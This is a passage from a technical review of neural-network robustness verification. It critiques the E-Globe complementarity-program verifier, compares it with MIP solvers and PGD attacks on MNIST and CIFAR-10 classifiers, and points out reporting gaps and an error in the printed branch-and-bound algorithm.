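GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025) is closer to the verification problem because it minimises the margin within a fixed radius. GAMS, which sells optimisation software, ran the test with its own product. It used one MNIST image, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, and measured the margin over the class with the second-highest score. It tested 30 networks with one to five hidden layers of 10 to 60 neurons each. CPLEX solved the integer program with a 4,000-second limit, and CONOPT, another local solver, solved the complementarity program.

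CPLEX finished on 23 of the networks. On 11 of these, CONOPT matched the true minimum to five decimal places. On the other 12, its upper bound was 0.001 to 1.2 too high. The average error over all 23 networks was 0.11, and none of the errors changed the verdict.

The two largest errors occurred on the two smallest networks. With a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, CONOPT returned a margin of 5.09 when the minimum was 3.89. With 20 neurons, it returned 1.04 instead of 0.50. A local solver can therefore miss the best activation pattern even when there are few to choose from, since 10 hidden neurons allow at most 1,024. CPLEX was also slightly faster on the 10-neuron network, taking 0.13 seconds compared with CONOPT's 0.16.

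CONOPT missed one attack that CPLEX found. On a network with four layers of 40 neurons, CPLEX found a margin of $-1.96$ before it ran out of time, but CONOPT stopped at $+5.49$. GAMS then restarted CONOPT from points spread evenly through the box. The second start gave a counterexample and the fifth reached $-1.96$, all in under five seconds. GAMS reports restarts only for this network, where CPLEX had already found an attack, so the result does not show how many starts an unfamiliar network would need.

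### E-Globe's gaps on MNIST

Li and colleagues measured the distance between each bound and $f^*$ on ten MNIST images, using their network with 100 hidden neurons. They solved the complementarity program with Ipopt and the integer program with Gurobi. They also tested three forms of bound propagation: CROWN; CROWN-IBP, which uses cruder interval arithmetic in the hidden layers; and α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the relaxation's lower lines to improve the bound.

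| Method | Type of bound | Mean gap, $\delta = 0.1$ | Mean gap, $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | lower | 68.01 | 2.57 |
| CROWN | lower | 42.73 | 0.472 |
| α-CROWN | lower | 35.53 | 0.467 |
| Complementarity program | upper | 0.43 | 0.0004 |

The original tables lack the column for the type of bound, so the four methods appear to compete at the same task. Li and colleagues claim tighter upper bounds than "six bound-propagation baselines", although the three in these tables give lower bounds. α-CROWN's bound has a much larger gap, but it can certify a safe network, which an upper bound cannot do however small its gap.

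The table still shows which bound is responsible for undecided cases. At $\delta = 0.1$, the average distance between α-CROWN's lower bound and the complementarity program's upper bound is $35.53 + 0.43 = 35.96$. The lower bound accounts for 99% of this distance, and for 99.9% at $\delta = 0.01$. Better local search could therefore narrow the interval only slightly on these images.

At the larger radius, the complementarity program took 1.36 seconds on average, compared with 161 seconds for the integer program. The ten integer-program runs therefore took about 1,610 seconds in total, so none can have reached the 2,500-second cap that Li and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. This means the MNIST reference values are probably true minima.

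But with only ten images, a mean gap of 0.43 could come from ten moderate errors or one error of 4.3. The relative gap, which divides by $|f^*|$, averaged 3.9%. At $\delta = 0.01$, it averaged 0.004%, which is less than the 0.01% gap at which Gurobi stops by default. Unless Li and colleagues tightened that setting, their reference values are not accurate enough to show whether Ipopt missed the minimum.

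### Runtime and the number of binary variables

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues plotted the runtimes for 100 images against the number of binary variables, one for each unstable neuron. Below about 180 binary variables, Ipopt took up to 30 seconds. Gurobi's times ranged from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs reached the 2,500-second time limit.

Gurobi can finish before Ipopt when there are few binary variables, and its answer comes with a proof. Above about 120 variables, Gurobi was typically a hundred times slower. Li and colleagues recommend their method for problems with at least a few hundred binary variables, although the advantage they report begins well below that.

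The paper describes Gurobi's runtimes as growing exponentially and Ipopt's as growing polynomially. The plot cannot establish either growth rate, because it covers only 100 images for one network and the slowest runs were cut off at the time limit.

These runtimes also measure different tasks. Gurobi has to find a good solution and then prove that no better one exists, while Ipopt only has to find one. A fairer comparison of them as attacks would record when Gurobi first found a solution as good as Ipopt's. Li and colleagues do not report this, but the other experiments give a partial answer. After an hour, CPLEX still had worse images than Ipopt on most of the largest distance problems. In the test by GAMS, CPLEX ran out of time on seven networks. CONOPT had found a lower margin on four of these, CPLEX had on two, and they were equal on one.

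MIP runtimes also depend on the formulation. Anderson and colleagues tested 100 problems on a small convolutional MNIST network with a radius of 0.1. With the standard big-M encoding, 79 still had no proof of optimality after 30 minutes. A stronger version, which adds inequalities during the search whenever the relaxed solution violates them, was about seven times faster on average. Writing out every inequality in advance is much less practical. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) reports that Gurobi needed more than an hour just to build that version for a small network.

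A factor of seven would not have closed the gap on MNIST, where Gurobi's average time was 118 times Ipopt's, but it shows that such ratios depend partly on the encoding. Li and colleagues gave Gurobi the neuron bounds from α-CROWN, which reduce the number of binary variables. GAMS created a binary variable for every hidden neuron, including stable ones, and left any simplification to CPLEX.

The average times also make MIP look faster than it would be if every run continued to the end. Yang and colleagues include runs that reached the one-hour limit, and Li and colleagues record such runs at the cap. Recording a run at its cap understates how long it would have taken. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) averages only over problems that every formulation solved, which leaves out the hardest ones.

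### Counts of biactive neurons

On the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues counted the neurons whose $p$ and $q$ were both approximately zero at Ipopt's solution. There were fewer than five such neurons in most cases and never more than ten. The number of binary variables was typically over 25 times as large. Such low counts are expected whenever the solution lies near a corner of the box, so they do not show that Ipopt found the right corner.

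The counts also depend on the threshold for "approximately zero." With a tolerance of $\tau = 10^{-5}$, a neuron whose input is exactly zero can have $p = q = 0.003$. A threshold below 0.003 would exclude this neuron, while a much higher one would include neurons that are clearly active or inactive. Li and colleagues say only that they use a small tolerance.

### Runs that end without a proof

When a MIP solver runs out of time, it may have both the value of its best solution and a proved lower bound, with the true minimum between them. Using either number as $f^*$ can give a wrong assessment of the local solver.

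GAMS's results show how large the mistake can be. On a network with four layers of 60 neurons, CPLEX reported a value of $7.56$ after 4,000 seconds, while CONOPT found an input with a margin of $-1.82$. GAMS calls the CPLEX value a bound, but it cannot be a lower bound because CONOPT's input has a lower margin, so it must be the best solution CPLEX had found. Treating it as $f^*$ would give CONOPT an absolute gap of $9.38$, even though CONOPT had the better answer and had shown that the network was unsafe.

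An apparent gap of zero also doesn't prove that the solvers found the minimum. For a network with four layers of 50 neurons, both returned $-7.70052$, but CPLEX ran out of time before proving it optimal. Their agreement makes the value more likely to be right, but both may have missed a lower one.

Li and colleagues say that $f^*$ comes from "an exact or high-fidelity solver", but not which value they used for the CIFAR-10 runs that reached the cap. The true gap could be larger than the reported one if they used Gurobi's best solution, or smaller if they used its lower bound. The same uncertainty affects their evaluation of PGD, which uses the same $f^*$.

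The reported gap is also an absolute value, $|\bar u - f^*|$, so it doesn't show whether the upper bound $\bar u$ was above or below the reference $f^*$. A value below the reference could be a better solution than Gurobi's or an error from the complementarity tolerance. Running the input through the network would show which, and reporting both of Gurobi's bounds would show how much of each gap is uncertain.

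Longer time limits would settle some of these cases, but a reliable $f^*$ would still be available only for networks that MIP can solve. The networks in these comparisons are small. The largest in *E-Globe* has 512 hidden neurons, and the largest in GAMS's test has 300. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* reports that Gurobi solved its smaller MNIST network but could not find a proper bound for a wider one in 30 minutes. On networks too large for MIP, a local solver may be the only practical source of good upper bounds, but these experiments cannot show how close those bounds are to $f^*$.

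### Code and replication

Li and colleagues posted *E-Globe* as a preprint on 4 February 2026 and promised to release the code, settings and random seeds. There appears to be no later version, public review, working code release or independent replication. The closest substitute for a replication is GAMS's test, whose code is public. But that test came out three months before *E-Globe*, used different networks and a different local solver, and covered only one image, so it cannot confirm the gaps *E-Globe* reports.

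## Experiments against projected gradient descent

PGD and the complementarity program both give upper bounds on $f^*$. PGD needs far less compute and runs on networks that no MIP solver can handle, so the program is worth running only if it finds lower margins than PGD would in the same time. Li and colleagues report a large advantage for the program, but they don't state PGD's settings, and results on other networks suggest that those settings matter a great deal.

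### The results on 100 CIFAR-10 images

Li and colleagues ran both methods on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their network has 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and it classifies about 57% of images correctly.

| | PGD, $\delta = 0.03$ | Program, $\delta = 0.03$ | PGD, $\delta = 0.01$ | Program, $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, $\lvert\bar u - f^*\rvert$ | 0.204 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
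| Mean relative gap, $\lvert\bar u - f^*\rvert / \lvert f^*\rvert$ | 5.781 | 0.008 | 0.32 | 0.0009 |
| Upper-bounding rate | 42% | 100% | 21% | 100% |

The program's mean gap is smaller than PGD's by a factor of 68 at the larger radius and 340 at the smaller one. These two radii differ by a factor of three, but *E-Globe* claims in its abstract that its bounds are tighter than PGD's across radii "spanning up to three orders of magnitude". The MNIST experiments go up to a radius of 0.1 and do not include PGD.

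### What the upper-bounding rate counts

Li and colleagues define the upper-bounding rate as the share of images on which a method obtains an optimal upper bound. PGD's figures do not fit that definition. A smaller box makes the problem easier, so PGD should reach the optimum more often at $\delta = 0.01$, yet its rate halves. The figures may instead be the share of images with a counterexample, which would fall because smaller perturbations change fewer labels. The paper supports this reading, since it attributes PGD's low rate to the images where PGD found no counterexample.

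The program's 100% appears to count any allowed input as a success, whereas PGD's score counts only inputs with a negative margin. Li and colleagues explain the 100% by saying that the program returned a bound for all 100 images. PGD would also score 100% by the program's rule, since its last input is always allowed. The program's score by PGD's rule would be the number of counterexamples it found, which the paper does not give.

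We can use the reported relative gaps to limit how many counterexamples each method missed, assuming that they are averages of the individual ratios over all 100 images. A method misses a counterexample when $f^*$ is negative but the method returns a bound of zero or more, and its relative gap on that image is then at least 1. At $\delta = 0.03$ the program's relative gaps average 0.008, so they add up to about 0.8, and the program missed no counterexamples if the reference values of $f^*$ are correct. This is stronger evidence for the program than the 100% rate. At $\delta = 0.01$ PGD's relative gaps add up to about 32, so it missed counterexamples on at most 32 images.

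### Which images the PGD averages include

Since Li and colleagues regard PGD's bound as invalid when it finds no counterexample, they might have averaged its gaps only over the images where it succeeded. At the larger radius, the relative gap rules this out. When PGD finds a counterexample, $f^* \le \bar u < 0$, and so

$$\frac{|\bar u - f^*|}{|f^*|} = 1 - \frac{|\bar u|}{|f^*|} < 1.$$

An average of 5.781 must therefore include images without a counterexample, which means that the paper's own averages use the bounds it calls invalid. (The alternative is that PGD went far below some of the reference values, which would count in its favour.)

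A few images could account for most of that average. Suppose $f^* = 0.001$ and PGD returns 0.201. The gap of 0.2 is typical for PGD in this experiment, but the relative gap is 200. Three such images would give an average of 6 even if PGD were exact on the other 97.

It is also unclear how Li and colleagues handled misclassified images. At 57% accuracy, we would expect the network to misclassify about 43 of 100 test images before any perturbation, and each would already be a counterexample when the correct class is compared with the class the network chose. PGD found counterexamples for only 21 at $\delta = 0.01$. Li and colleagues may have left out misclassified images, measured the margin against some other class, or used training images. They also don't specify whether $\delta$ applies before or after pixel normalisation.

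In absolute terms, PGD also improved oddly little at the smaller radius. Its mean gap fell only from 0.204 to 0.17, while the program's fell by a factor of six. Both methods should do better in a smaller box, because fewer neurons can switch and the network is closer to affine. If the network is affine on the box, PGD reaches the exact minimum once its steps add up to $2\delta$, since every pixel can then cross its whole interval and stop at the correct end.

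PGD may have taken too few steps, or stopped at the first counterexample, which saves time but can leave the margin just below zero. It may also have optimised the wrong objective. PGD often maximises the cross-entropy loss, which rises when any wrong class gains on the correct one. If $f$ compares "dog" with "ship" and the attack changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" because that is easier, the attack succeeds but gives a poor bound on $f$.

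### Two milliseconds and thirty seconds

PGD took 0.002 seconds per image on average, while the program took up to about 30 seconds on the same network. In 30 seconds, PGD could run 15,000 times in sequence. Li and colleagues do not give the number of steps or restarts. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through about 850,000 weights, so PGD probably had time for a few dozen steps from a single start, unless the average comes from running many images in one batch.

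How much the unused time would have helped depends on how likely a single run is to find a counterexample:

| Chance of success per run | After 500 runs (1 second) | After 15,000 runs (30 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 14% |

In the first two rows, giving PGD equal time would remove its disadvantage at finding counterexamples. In the last row it would not, and the program would have found a counterexample that PGD almost never finds. We cannot tell which case applies from one average per method. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reported that restarts change robust accuracy only marginally, as we would expect if a PGD run's chance of finding a counterexample were near one or near zero for most images.

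### How many counterexamples PGD misses

To count the images on which PGD misses an adversarial example, we need networks for which an exact method has determined whether each image has one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports such results for several MNIST networks, obtained with Gurobi. For one convolutional network at a radius of 0.1, the exact method found that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so, and PGD found 4.11% of the test images to be so.

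Those percentages make PGD look better than it was, because they include the 1.89% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Of the 249 images that the network classified correctly but an attacker could flip, PGD missed 27, or 11%. Salman and colleagues ran the same exact method on a network with two layers of 100 neurons, retrained for each of four radii. The same subtraction gives these figures:

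| Source | Network | Radius | Correct but vulnerable images | PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | convolutional | 0.1 | 249 | 11% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | convolutional | 0.2 | 645 | 18% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | convolutional | 0.3 | 1,439 | 21% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | convolutional | 0.4 | 2,285 | 43% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | 200 + 200 neurons | 0.1 | 572 | 12% |
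| Salman and colleagues | 100 + 100 neurons | 0.1 | 1,036 | 10% |
| Salman and colleagues | 100 + 100 neurons | 0.2 | 2,061 | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 100 + 100 neurons | 0.3 | 2,063 | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 100 + 100 neurons | 0.4 | 1,520 | 9% |

PGD's misses increase steeply with the radius on the convolutional networks but not on the fully connected ones, so the radius alone does not explain the misses.

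Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start per image and looked at which images it missed. It nearly always succeeded when a small perturbation could change the label, but its success rate dropped sharply when the smallest sufficient perturbation was close to the allowed radius. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some counterexample, and these basins probably take up less of the box when counterexamples exist only near its edge. On such images $f^*$ is usually just below zero, which makes a relative gap very large. This may partly explain the 5.781 in *E-Globe*.

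Exact methods can also find fewer adversarial inputs than PGD when they run out of time. When Tjeng and colleagues used the open-source solver GLPK instead of Gurobi, they found adversarial inputs for only 3.50% of images on the first network in the table, compared with 4.11% for PGD.

All nine rows are for networks trained for robustness, while Li and colleagues used ordinary training. Salman and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks. At a radius of 0.05, PGD and the MIP solver both gave a robust error of 53.37%, but the solver left another 41% of the images undecided after an hour each, so PGD may have missed some adversarial inputs.

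Their measurements of the smallest label-changing perturbation limit PGD's error. On the ten CIFAR-10 images they tested, PGD's perturbation was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius, so it was at most twice the true minimum. It may have been much closer to the minimum, because Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius was less than half the true minimum even on small MNIST networks with ordinary training.

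### Stronger attacks on the same networks

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) introduced an early alternative to gradient steps, which optimises directly over the network's linear regions. Later attacks combine several methods and run for longer. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs two versions of PGD with different losses; FAB, which looks for a nearby point on the decision boundary; and Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients. All its settings are fixed in advance, so users cannot weaken it by choosing a poor step size.

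Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining attacks. On some classifiers one attack fails badly, but they always found another that worked well. Two attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images. Even AutoAttack does not always find the lowest robust accuracy, so the leaderboard used in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lists a separate best known accuracy for each of more than 120 defended models.

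In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied a much larger search to eight networks and all 10,000 test images. They ran two variants of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, and then AutoAttack. They passed the images on which every attack failed to a verifier, and called an image hard if the verifier could not prove it robust either.

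Two of their CIFAR-10 networks came from Tjeng and colleagues, so the two searches can be compared directly. On the smaller network, the attacks found counterexamples for 1,071 correctly classified images, and the verifier proved the other 5,015 safe, so the attacks had found every vulnerable image. The PGD attack in the earlier paper had found only 909 of the 1,071, missing 15%. On the other network, a residual network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, the earlier PGD attack missed over 22% of the vulnerable images, while the larger search missed at most one.

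Weak settings therefore explain nearly all of PGD's misses on these two networks. *E-Globe* doesn't state its PGD settings, which is a serious problem because a two-millisecond search is closer to the earlier PGD than to half a million steps per variant. But both networks came from certified training, which tends to make verification easy, and the other six were harder to settle. On those six, the attacks succeeded on 13,430 images and left 3,200 hard ones.

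Zhang and colleagues then attacked the hard images with a new method, BaB-Attack, which searches over activation patterns instead of inputs. It found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200, while Gurobi found them for 56 with the same one-hour limit. The earlier attacks, which take less compute, had therefore found between 81% and 99.3% of all vulnerable images. The lower figure assumes that every hard image is vulnerable, and the upper figure assumes that only those 88 are.

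Much of BaB-Attack's success came from using PGD's near misses, which are inputs whose margins are positive but small. It keeps a pool of these inputs and runs each through the network to find its activation pattern. It then fixes the neurons on which most of the inputs agree and uses a small integer program to choose the states of the rest. On one MNIST network with 616 hard images, the method found adversarial inputs for 6 without this step and 31 with it. Zhang and colleagues also tried restarting PGD from the near misses, but this did not help because PGD had already optimised them.

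Their margins are the closest evidence we have on how tight a strong PGD bound is. On images that no attack broke, BaB-Attack reached noticeably lower margins than either PGD variant or AutoAttack on all four networks plotted. So PGD's bound stayed above $f^*$ on many of these images even with 500 restarts, though the images were chosen for being hard. Huan Zhang, the first author, is also an author of *E-Globe*, which cites BaB-Attack but does not compare the program with it.

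### Where PGD has the advantage

These results support trying PGD first for someone who needs only one counterexample, because it found most of the known counterexamples in every experiment above, usually within seconds. Zhang and colleagues also recommend using simpler attacks first, as a filter. They describe BaB-Attack as mostly useful for hard instances because it can easily take a few minutes.

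PGD also scales better. A GPU can run it from hundreds of starting points at once. At each iteration, Ipopt has to solve a linear system containing all the network's constraints. For the residual network above, the full complementarity program would have more than 200,000 variables. Only about 1,900 of the network's neurons are unstable on average, so many of the variables could be eliminated, but the remaining equations would be denser. PGD needs neither the constraints nor the neuron bounds, so it can attack models for which nobody can compute useful bounds.

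The argument for using the program instead of PGD is stronger when we need the worst margin rather than just any counterexample, because PGD's success rate does not measure how close PGD gets to $f^*$.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give both methods the same problem. PGD should minimise the margin $f$ against the same wrong class as the program, and continue after $f$ reaches zero. The researchers should say how they treat misclassified images, and should run every final input through the original network so that the program's tolerance gives it no advantage.

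Each method should then have the same amount of time on stated hardware. A single cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, so it would be better to record the lowest margin found after 0.01 seconds, 0.1 seconds and so on up to 30 seconds. PGD will almost certainly lead at the start. We want to know whether the program overtakes it, and on how many images. Since PGD benefits from a GPU and Ipopt mostly does not, the test should report the cost of the hardware as well as the time.

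Both methods can get trapped, so the choice of starting points could decide the outcome. Running each from the same random inputs would separate the effect of the method from the effect of luck. The next step would be to start the program from PGD's best input and keep whichever answer is lower, which can only improve on PGD's bound. Two controls would show where any improvement comes from:

- Run PGD for the additional time that the program uses. If this closes the gap, the program's advantage was only a larger budget.
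- Solve the linear program for the activation pattern that PGD reached. If this closes the gap, PGD had found a good pattern and needed only a more exact finish.

If the program still finds lower margins than both controls, it must be reaching better activation patterns, which is the advantage Li and colleagues suggest.

The test should include larger and robustly trained networks. Exact reference values may still be possible for these, because the difficulty for a MIP solver depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. One MNIST network in Tjeng and colleagues has 48,064 ReLUs, about 94 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network in *E-Globe*. At a radius of 0.1, only 312 were unstable on average, and Gurobi decided whether the minimum margin was negative for all but about one of the 10,000 images, taking 46 seconds per image on average. Finding the exact minimum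 could take longer, but it should often be possible.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) offers further test cases with known answers. It uses MIP to compute the exact radius $r^*$ at which some wrong class first matches the correct one, then picks radii below $r^*$ so that every instance is safe. To test attacks, one could instead pick radii slightly above $r^*$, where counterexamples usually exist but are rare. Tjeng and colleagues found PGD weakest in such cases.

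Soltanalian gives a formula for the optimum of his constructed networks, and MIP confirmed it to within $10^{-14}$ on networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs. When blocks with separate inputs are added together, the optimum of the whole is the sum of the blocks' optima, so the exact answer is known even for networks too large for any MIP solver. The blocks need careful selection, because one of them encodes eight clauses of which every true-or-false assignment violates exactly one. Every corner of that block's box is optimal, so a local method that reached any corner would get a perfect score.

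The test would not need $f^*$ on the hard images from Zhang and colleagues. About 3,100 of these images remained undecided after BaB-Attack. Newer verifiers may have settled some since 2022, but any counterexample that the program found among the rest would be one that PGD had missed in 500 restarts.

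## Local solutions inside branch and bound

A local solver's answer $\bar u$ exceeds $f^*$ by at most $\bar u - \underline l$, where $\underline l$ is a certified lower bound on $f^*$. At first this gap is usually too wide to be useful, mostly because the lower bound is loose. Branch and bound narrows it by splitting the problem on the states of unstable neurons. Each split leaves fewer neurons to relax, so the lower bounds tend to rise. Li and colleagues' verifier, E-Globe, gets its lower bounds from bound propagation and its upper bounds from the complementarity program.

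### The steps of the algorithm

E-Globe first runs α-CROWN on the whole allowed set, which gives a range for every neuron and a lower bound on $f^*$. If the lower bound is positive, the network is safe and the algorithm stops. Otherwise Ipopt solves the complementarity program. If the result is negative, the solver has found a counterexample and the algorithm stops.

If neither step settles the question, E-Globe repeats the following loop:

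1. Take the part of the problem with the smallest lower bound and choose one of its unstable neurons.
2. Split the part in two, with the neuron active in one half and inactive in the other.
3. Compute a lower bound for each half with β-CROWN, and discard any half whose bound is positive.
4. After a set number of these bound calculations, solve the complementarity program again on the current half.

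The loop ends when a local solve gives a counterexample, the global lower bound becomes positive, the gap $\bar u - \underline l$ falls to a chosen $\varepsilon$ or below, or the algorithm reaches an iteration limit.

β-CROWN is a version of bound propagation that takes account of the splits. On the half where neuron $j$ is active, its input $z_j$ is nonnegative, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of $z_j$ cannot raise the objective there:

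$$\min_{x \in C,\; z_j(x) \ge 0} f(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in C} \bigl(f(x) - \beta z_j(x)\bigr) \qquad \text{for every } \beta \ge 0.$$

β-CROWN relaxes the remaining unstable neurons and adjusts $\beta$ to make the bound as high as possible. For example, take $f(x) = x$ on $[-1, 1]$, restricted to the half where $x \ge 0$. With $\beta = 0$ the bound is $-1$, because the calculation ignores the restriction. With $\beta = 1$ it is $0$, the true minimum on that half.

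Li and colleagues recommend spacing the local solves so that each takes about as long as all the bound calculations before the next one. In their MNIST experiment at radius 0.1, a local solve took about 12 times as long as an α-CROWN bound. If a β-CROWN bound took about as long as an α-CROWN one, E-Globe would solve the program again after about every dozen bounds. GPUs can bound many parts at once, which would make local solves much rarer.

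### How fixing a neuron changes the program

Fixing a neuron as active replaces its product constraint with $q = 0$ and $p = z$. Because $p$ must still be nonnegative, $z \ge 0$ as well. Fixing the neuron as inactive gives $p = 0$ and $z = -q$. Either choice replaces one product constraint with at most three linear equations and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The linear system that Ipopt solves at each iteration changes by a matrix of rank at most four.

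The solution from before the split (the parent's solution) is therefore often a good starting point. E-Globe reuses that solution's primal values (the input and neuron values) and dual values (the constraint multipliers). The multipliers indicate which constraints are binding, so the solver does not have to identify them all again. For an image, these constraints include the limits on hundreds of pixels.

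In the first five rounds of branching on one representative case, this warm start made each solve 2 to 5 times faster. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues claim a speedup of up to an order of magnitude, which this measurement does not support. Their implementation passes the old values to Ipopt, which still factorises the full system at every iteration, so the solves probably need fewer iterations that each take about as long as before.

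The roof network from the earlier examples shows how solving again after a split can find a lower minimum. Its output falls from a peak at $x = 0$ to $0.1$ at $x = 1$, where only the first neuron is active, and to $-0.3$ at $x = -1$, where only the second is. Suppose the first solve stops at the poor local minimum $x = 1$ and E-Globe then splits on the first neuron. In the half where this neuron is active, $x = 1$ is still a local minimum, so a warm-started solver returns it again. The other half requires $x \le 0$, and the program there is linear once the second neuron is known to be active, so the solver moves to $x = -1$ and finds the true minimum of $-0.3$.

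In general, the child problem that contains the parent's solution keeps it as a local minimum, so a warm-started solve there is quick but usually finds nothing new. The child problem that excludes the parent's solution can force the solver into a better activation pattern, but the warm start is less accurate there. The reported speedup does not separate the two cases.

### Updating the global bounds

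If the parts together cover the allowed set, the worst input is in one of them. The global bounds are therefore

$$\underline l = \min_i \underline l(C_i), \qquad \bar u = \min_i \bar u(C_i),$$

where $C_i$ are the parts. One counterexample in any part makes the whole network unsafe. As *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) puts the rule, the original problem has a counterexample if and only if at least one subproblem does. To prove the network safe, the verifier must therefore prove every part safe.

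The algorithm printed in the E-Globe paper updates the upper bound correctly but takes the maximum of the lower bounds. On the roof network, this mistake would certify an unsafe network as safe. Relaxing both neurons gives a lower bound of $-0.3$ for the whole interval. After the split on the first neuron, the bounds are:

| Part | Lower bound | Best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interval | −0.3 | 0.1 |
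| First neuron active ($x \ge 0$) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First neuron inactive ($x \le 0$) | −0.3 | none yet |

The correct global lower bound is $\min(0.1, -0.3) = -0.3$. The gap is still $0.4$, so the search continues on the left half and finds the counterexample. The printed rule instead gives $\max(-0.3, 0.1, -0.3) = 0.1$. If no new local solve is due yet, the upper bound is also $0.1$. The gap is then zero, the loop ends, and the algorithm returns "safe" because its lower bound is positive.

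The experiments probably used the correct rule, because with a maximum the search would have ended soon after any one part was proved safe, and on the paper's hard instance it ran for hundreds of rounds. A maximum is valid when comparing two lower bounds for the same part. For example, each half of a split part contains only some of its parent's inputs, so the parent's lower bound also holds for the half, which can use the higher of that bound and its own.

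A second problem arises when the algorithm must locate $f^*$, not just decide its sign. Suppose part A has a lower bound of $0.05$ and a true minimum of $0.08$. Part B has a true minimum of $0.2$, which the local solver has found, but its lower bound is still negative. The algorithm discards A as safe and splits B until B's lower bound reaches $0.19$. If it then computes the interval for $f^*$ from the remaining parts alone, it will report $[0.19, 0.2]$. The verdict of "safe" is still correct, but the interval excludes the true value of $0.08$. Including A's lower bound gives the correct interval $[0.05, 0.2]$.

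The printed algorithm discards a part once a local solve there finds a counterexample, meaning an input with a negative value. This is harmless if the search then stops and reports "unsafe", but a part where the solver found $-0.1$ may also contain an input with $f = -0.5$. To locate $f^*$ within $\varepsilon$, the search can safely discard a part only when its lower bound is at least $\bar u - \varepsilon$, because then no input there can improve on the best known value $\bar u$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

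### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of the splits strongly affects how many parts the search has to bound. E-Globe starts from a rule called Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which quickly estimates how much splitting on each unstable neuron would raise the lower bound. FSB keeps a few promising neurons, scores each by computing a better bound, and splits on the one with the highest score. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls FSB one of the current state-of-the-art heuristics.

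Li and colleagues add a bonus for agreeing with the activation pattern of the local solution:

$$s_a(C_i) = s(C_i) + \lambda\,\frac{n_m}{|U|}.$$

Here $s$ is the FSB score, $U$ is the set of unstable neurons, $n_m$ is the number of them whose states in part $C_i$ match the local solution, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The global lower bound rises only when the worst part's bound rises. If the local solution's value is close to $f^*$, the parts around it will be among the last to have their bounds raised, so it makes sense to work on them early. If the local solution is poor, such as $x = 1$ on the roof network, the bonus favours the wrong side.

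It is unclear how this formula affects the choice of neuron. Suppose there are 100 unstable neurons and the search has fixed 10 of them in agreement with the local solution. Whichever neuron it splits next, one half will have 11 matches and the other 10. Every candidate therefore gets the same bonus, and the FSB ranking doesn't change. The bonus can change the ranking if $n_m$ also counts neurons that become stable because of the split, but the paper does not say whether it does. The bonus also cannot affect which part E-Globe selects next, because E-Globe selects parts by their lower bounds alone.

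Li and colleagues tested the bonus on one hard instance, case 42, on which the MIP solver took more than 2,000 seconds to find $f^*$. Every nonzero weight they tried raised the lower bound faster than standard FSB. The difference became clear after about 200 rounds of branching and levelled off after 500, and $\lambda = 0.1$ worked best. They picked this weight on the same instance, so it may not be the best elsewhere. FSB scores are in the same units as $f$, so a weight of 0.1 would also have a different effect on a network with larger margins.

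On the same instance, E-Globe's first local solves gave an upper bound close to $f^*$, and the gap then shrank mainly because the lower bound rose. Repeating the local solves therefore helped little, however fast the warm start made them. It would help more where the first solve stops at a poor minimum, as on the roof network.

### Ending without a verdict

A complete verifier always proves the property or finds a counterexample if given enough time. Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as incomplete because it may stop before doing either. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, it can stop at the interval $[-0.004, 0.003]$, which locates $f^*$ to within 0.007 but doesn't determine its sign. The iteration limit can also end the search while the interval is wider than $\varepsilon$, so the paper's claim that every result comes with an interval no wider than $\varepsilon$ is too strong.

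Neither reason comes from the local solver. Splitting on every unstable neuron would leave linear programs that a solver can solve exactly, but there could be $2^n$ of them. Verifiers that are complete in theory face the same practical limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that its time limit of 60 or 300 seconds per query makes its branch and bound incomplete in practice.

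If the bounds are correct, a gap of $0.05$ certifies that no allowed input has a value more than $0.05$ below the best one found. But the input found may still be far from the true worst input, because two distant inputs can have almost the same value. The certificate also covers only one wrong class.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ also affects the comparison with MIP. On case 42, Li and colleagues found that E-Globe's speedup grew rapidly as they increased $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 1. With a gap of 1, E-Globe could stop at an interval such as $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is easier than finding $f^*$ exactly. MIP solvers can also stop at a chosen gap, so a fair comparison would measure the time each method needs to reach the same gap. Li and colleagues do not say whether they let Gurobi stop this way.

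Li and colleagues write that E-Globe handles nearly all instances in practice, but they tested the full search on only one instance. They list α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, among their baselines but do not report how many images each verifier settled.

### How leading verifiers use attacks and branching

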